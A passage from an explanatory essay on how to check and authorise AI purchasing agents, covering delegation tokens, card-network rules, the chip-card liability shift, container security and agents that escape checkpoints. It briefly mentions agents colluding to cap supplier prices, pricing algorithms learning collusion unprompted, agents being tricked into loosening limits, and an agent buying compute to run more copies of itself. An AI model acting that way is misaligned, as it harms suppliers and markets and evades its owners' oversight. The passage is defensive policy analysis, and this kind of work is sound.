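Payment authorisation is the best place for a safety check overall. On Forter's network, agents place most of their orders through shops' ordinary pages, where they don't have to identify themselves. A credential check built into the new shopping protocols would miss these orders, but a check at payment authorisation could still cover them because they have to be paid for.

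However, a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Payments that everyone has authorised can also cause harm. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of purchasing agents that agree with one another to cap what they pay suppliers. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being instructed to. Each payment would pass the bank's check, so a competition authority would have to compare many firms' records to detect the collusion.

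API access is a better place to check what an agent is buying, because the seller knows its own products. This check matters most for a few dangerous products. For example, many companies that make synthetic DNA to order already screen their customers and the sequences they request. Such a company could ask for a named scientist and a laboratory address on every order, including those placed by agents.

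A laboratory's decision to release a model affects everyone who later uses it, but the laboratory has to decide before it knows what they will do. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can suspend a customer afterwards. Insurers see more of how a model is used, and could charge less to firms whose agents have spending limits and reliable logs. But an insurer that excludes harm caused by AI, as American insurers may now do, has no reason to inspect the agent.

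### How an agent could show whom it acts for

Chan and colleagues describe three parts of an identity system for agents:

- **Identity binding** confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner.
- **Certification** attaches claims that others can verify, such as which tools the agent can use or how often a person reviews its work.
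- **An agent ID** is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, to which the owner's identity and any certificates can be attached. Two copies of the same model may have different owners and tools, so the model's name isn't enough.

A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private but reveal it in a dispute, as internet providers sometimes do in criminal investigations.

An identity doesn't establish authority, however. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, observes that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to prove both. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards that let people log in to one site with an account from another, or let an app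 read their calendar. For the sensor order, it would work roughly like this:

1. The purchasing manager logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed token that identifies the manager.
2. The manager registers the agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. The manager signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It might allow the agent to buy pressure sensors for up to $30,000 until Friday.
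4. The agent shows the tokens to the supplier. The supplier's computer checks the signatures with the provider, confirms that the permission is still valid and compares the order with the limits.

If somebody hijacks the agent and tries to order $70,000 of sensors, the supplier's computer can reject the order. The manager can also revoke the permission before Friday. AP2's signed authorisations work similarly for purchases, but a delegation token could also cover other tasks, such as reading an account or filing a customs form.

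Limits written in everyday language, such as "Don't share anything sensitive", are open to interpretation, and a clever message might persuade an AI model to interpret them loosely. South and colleagues therefore recommend limiting which accounts, files and websites an agent can reach, in a fixed format that ordinary software can enforce even if someone tricks the agent. An AI model can translate the manager's instructions into this format for the manager to check. The system can ask the manager about unusual cases, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

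*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, explains that OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to consent and that delegation happens in a single step. Neither assumption holds when, for example, a purchasing agent creates a second agent to arrange freight. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse its owner's token or give it a permanent key with broad permissions. Both practices make it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

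*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would bar agents from passing on more permission than they have. The pump maker's agent could let its freight agent spend $1,500 on shipping but not $40,000. The supplier or carrier would have to check every link in the chain of delegation. According to *AI Identity*, the lack of a standard format for these chains was still keeping companies from adopting such systems in April 2026.

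Even a good format depends on who issues the credentials. Chan and colleagues cite the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal.

Credentials can also reveal private information about the people behind agents. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. If every airline and hotel saw the same identifier, they could combine what they know about the traveller. South and colleagues suggest credentials that reveal only the claims a transaction needs. The sensor supplier, for example, could learn that the agent is allowed to spend $30,000 without seeing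 what else it is allowed to do.

### Standards and card rules by late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started work on agents' identities in 2026 but had not issued a standard for them by the end of November. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents. NIST also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative that month, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

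The proposal drew more than 600 responses, but the programme for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the project as planned. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a NIST series on the subject, had appeared two weeks earlier. The most definite result was a set of more general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which NIST (2026) published in final form in September. They should make any credential built on such tokens harder to steal.

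The first stage of NIST's project covers agents that a company runs on its own systems. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage. The sensor supplier is dealing with an outside agent from a buyer it doesn't know, so the project won't help the supplier much at first.

Other bodies were also at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST in March that the identity systems agents need were "still maturing". Flanagan reports that working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, were still discussing in November how to distinguish a program from one running copy of it. The American official Doug Cossa said in August that government agencies had no unified system for identifying their own AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for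 Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reviews the existing protocols and concludes that they don't settle who is legally responsible for what an agent does.

Card networks have moved faster, partly because they can change their own rules without waiting for a standards body. By late 2026 Visa and Mastercard both had tokens that limit or identify an agent's payments. Mastercard added risk-assessment services to its Agent Pay programme in September (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments*, 2026). Visa uses payment credentials to verify agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026), and it announced a new version of its wallet for agents on 22 November. PayPal's terms for a new kind of agent payment took effect the next day (PYMNTS, *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

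These companies can already stop a payment that breaks a limit. They have not agreed on who pays when an agent stays within its limit but buys the wrong thing. Bankers were still debating this at an industry conference in November.

### Chip cards and the liability shift

American card networks have used liability to spread a security check before. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief can copy it onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copied card much harder to use. But the chip helps only if the bank puts it on the card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. For years, American banks and shops had little reason to pay for their part before the other did.

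In 2011 Visa announced that from 1 October 2015 it would change who bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, and the other large networks adopted similar rules. Until then, the bank that issued the original card usually bore it. Under the new rule, the loss fell on whichever side had not adopted the chip, so the shop generally paid if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop still swiped the stripe. If both sides had upgraded, or neither had, the bank still paid.

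Suppose a shop takes $3,000 a year in payments from counterfeit cards, and a new terminal costs $600. Before the change, the terminal would have saved the shop nothing, because the bank bore the loss. Afterwards, it would have paid for itself in under three months. In terms of the earlier model of adoption, the networks raised the shop's gain from upgrading above the cost, and no government had to order the change.

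Visa counted 392,000 American shops that accepted chip cards in September 2015. By the end of 2017 there were 2.7 million, or 59% of the total. At shops that had upgraded, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 76% between December 2015 and December 2017. Petrol stations took longer because their card readers are built into the pumps. The card networks first gave them until October 2017, then extended the deadline to October 2020 and finally to April 2021.

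Much of the fraud moved to places the chip didn't protect. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip didn't cause all of the increase in remote fraud, but total card fraud still rose. Some merchants sued the card networks in 2016. They said they had bought chip terminals but had to keep paying for fraud while they waited for the networks to certify the terminals.

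The networks could write a similar rule for agents. If a buyer's bank supports signed authorisations and a shop doesn't check them, the shop would pay for purchases that the buyer never authorised. If the shop checks them but the agent's developer doesn't support them, the developer would pay. The rule would probably spread the check within a few years. It would work less well against harm to people outside the transaction. When a thief uses a copied card, the customer complains and the bank knows how much is missing. If an agent buys chemicals for a weapon with its owner's approval, nobody disputes the payment, so the rule gives the shop no reason to ask questions.

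### Container security after 2001

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials feared that terrorists would hide a weapon in one of the millions of shipping containers arriving each year. A search on arrival might be too late, so they moved the checks to the ports where ships were loaded.

In January 2002 the US Customs Service announced the Container Security Initiative. American officers went to foreign ports, picked out suspicious containers and asked local officials to scan or open them. By 2007 the programme covered 58 ports, which handled more than 80% of the containers bound for the United States.

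The officers needed information to decide which containers were suspicious. From December 2002, shipping lines had to send details of their cargo at least 24 hours before loading it, and customs could order them to leave a container behind. Customs no longer accepted vague descriptions such as "freight of all kinds". In 2009 it began to require more data, including the manufacturer's name and where the container was packed.

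In a law of August 2007, Congress went further and required every container bound for the United States to be scanned at the foreign port, with both an imaging machine and a radiation detector, by July 2012. Customs tried this at several ports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that Customs had scanned 54 to 86% of the containers at three small ports but no more than about 5% at larger ones. The law let the Department of Homeland Security extend the deadline by two years at a time, which it did in 2012 and again in later years, and nobody has carried out the requirement. In 2016 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that scanning every container would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years.

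The data rule was much easier to enforce than universal scanning. Shipping lines already had most of the information, and a line that refused to send it would lose access to the American market. Universal scanning required hundreds of foreign ports to find space for the machines, hire staff and slow their traffic, mainly for another country's benefit, and it failed largely because too many counterparties had to adapt. Neither programme's effect on terrorism is measurable, since nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them.

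Requiring a person to review every order an agent places would have the same problem as universal scanning. Suppose agents place a million orders, of which 1,000 are harmful and cause losses of $1,000 each. At $5 per review, checking them all costs $5 million and prevents $1 million of losses. If a computer can use the data sent with each order to pick out the riskiest 5%, and these include 60% of the harmful orders, reviewing only those costs $250,000 and prevents $600,000 of losses. The other 40% of harmful orders still get through, which may be acceptable for unwanted sensors but not for dangerous pathogens, where reviewing every order would be worth the cost.

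### Agents that avoid the checkpoints

#### Agents used inside one firm

Other firms' checks don't reach an agent that works only on its owner's computers, because it needs no consent from a supplier or bank. This is a serious gap, since AI laboratories use agents to speed up their own research, and a release decision doesn't cover a model that the laboratory keeps for itself. A company can require its own agents to carry credentials and stay within limits, which is the aim of NIST's project, but then it is checking itself. An outside check would have to take place inside the laboratory. METR's eleven-week visit to Anthropic shows that this is possible, at least when the company agrees to it.

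#### Agents that pass for people

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that an agent in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. Loosemore proposes limiting the action, whoever takes it. A service can cap the amount, ask the customer again before anything irreversible, send a receipt and provide a way to undo the result. These measures protect the service even if it never detects the agent. But human customers also have to complete the extra confirmations, and an agent that can read its owner's messages may be able to answer them.

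Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, so that a service could shut out agents during an attack without interrupting people. In 2025 they warned that the time to encourage such channels might be short, because agents could soon learn to use pages made for people. By late 2026 agents were using those pages routinely. Services can still attract agents to a separate channel by making it faster or allowing more requests, but they can no longer count on agents needing one.

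#### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model and train away its safeguards. The developer can't recall it, so it can only check the model before release. Later checks have to focus on the agent's owner and the action the agent is taking. The sensor supplier could accept an order from an open-weight model if the pump maker signs the authorisation and takes responsibility for the result. Chan and colleagues also note that no hosting company can monitor an agent that runs on its owner's machine, so they want the firms that deal with such agents to be able to report incidents. These measures would not stop an owner who wants to use the model for hacking.

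#### Payment systems without gatekeepers

A program can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account and send it without a card network's approval, but most suppliers want ordinary money. The large exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money have to check who their customers are, and the companies behind the largest dollar-tracking stablecoins can freeze coins. These controls would weaken if agents could buy what they needed from sellers who also kept their money in cryptocurrency. Computing power is probably the most worrying purchase, since an agent with enough of it could run more copies of itself.

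### Friction and market power

Safety checks can annoy customers and drive some away. Suppose a shop with $10 million in annual sales asks customers to confirm each order that an agent places. If this reduces sales by 3% and the shop keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, it loses $60,000 in profit a year. If the confirmations prevent only $20,000 of losses, the shop will probably drop them. AI developers face similar pressure. Chan and colleagues suspect that some will hesitate to let users restrict activities the developers profit from, such as purchases.

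Liability can change this calculation. If the shop also had to pay for $50,000 of losses that now fall on others, the confirmations would save it $70,000 and be worth keeping. But the liability has to fall on someone who can prevent the harm. Chan and colleagues point out that if users can easily undo an agent's mistakes at someone else's expense, they have less reason to supervise it, and developers have less reason to prevent mistakes. They suggest that users who want this protection could pay a premium and part of each loss, as with ordinary insurance.

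A safety check also gives power to whoever runs it. Those who decide what software may do are gaining the most valuable position in business payments, according to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A marketplace could reject a rival's agent for failing security standards that it doesn't apply to its own, and an agent developer could refuse to recognise identities issued by its competitors.

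The second test therefore involves a trade-off between a check that is easier to supervise and improve because few bodies run it, and the greater power each body then has to charge more and exclude people. Regulators could reduce the harm by requiring a gatekeeper to publish its criteria, admit any agent that meets them and give reasons for a refusal. They could also keep the company that issues credentials separate from the companies that compete to sell agents. It would still be hard to tell an honest security concern from an excuse, because a gatekeeper can't publish everything it knows about fraud without helping fraudsters.

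### Whether early standards can be tightened later

A weak standard can last for decades once everyone depends on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which the internet's networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. Any network can claim to have a route to any other, and the protocol has no built-in way to verify this. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it because it helps little until many others use it too.

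Other checks have become much stricter. Customs asked for more cargo data in 2009, six years after it began enforcing the first rule. Card networks moved American shops from the magnetic stripe to the chip after decades. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has marked every unencrypted website as "not secure", which gave millions of sites a reason to add encryption. In each case, a few organisations could penalise those who didn't upgrade, but nobody has comparable power over all the networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol.

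Payment checks for agents should therefore be easier to tighten than identity credentials from many competing issuers. Shopping protocols probably fall in between. UCP uses only the functions that both sides support, so a newer, stricter version can spread gradually. However, a dishonest platform could claim to support only the old version. The shop can prevent this by refusing old versions, but it may not want to while many honest customers' agents still use them.

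Some details are much harder to add later than others. A bank can lower a spending limit from $1,000 to $500 overnight, but if credentials never expire, or have no field for the person who gave the authority, every issuer and shop may have to change its software to fix this. Early standards should therefore include expiry dates, a way to revoke permission, a record of each delegation and the name of a liable party, though only authorised people need to see that name. The rules on which actions need a person's approval can wait until there is more evidence about what goes wrong.

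Waiting for a complete standard would also be risky. Millions of people already give agents their passwords, and shops are getting used to orders that carry no credential. The longer this continues, the more customers a shop will lose when it starts to require a credential.
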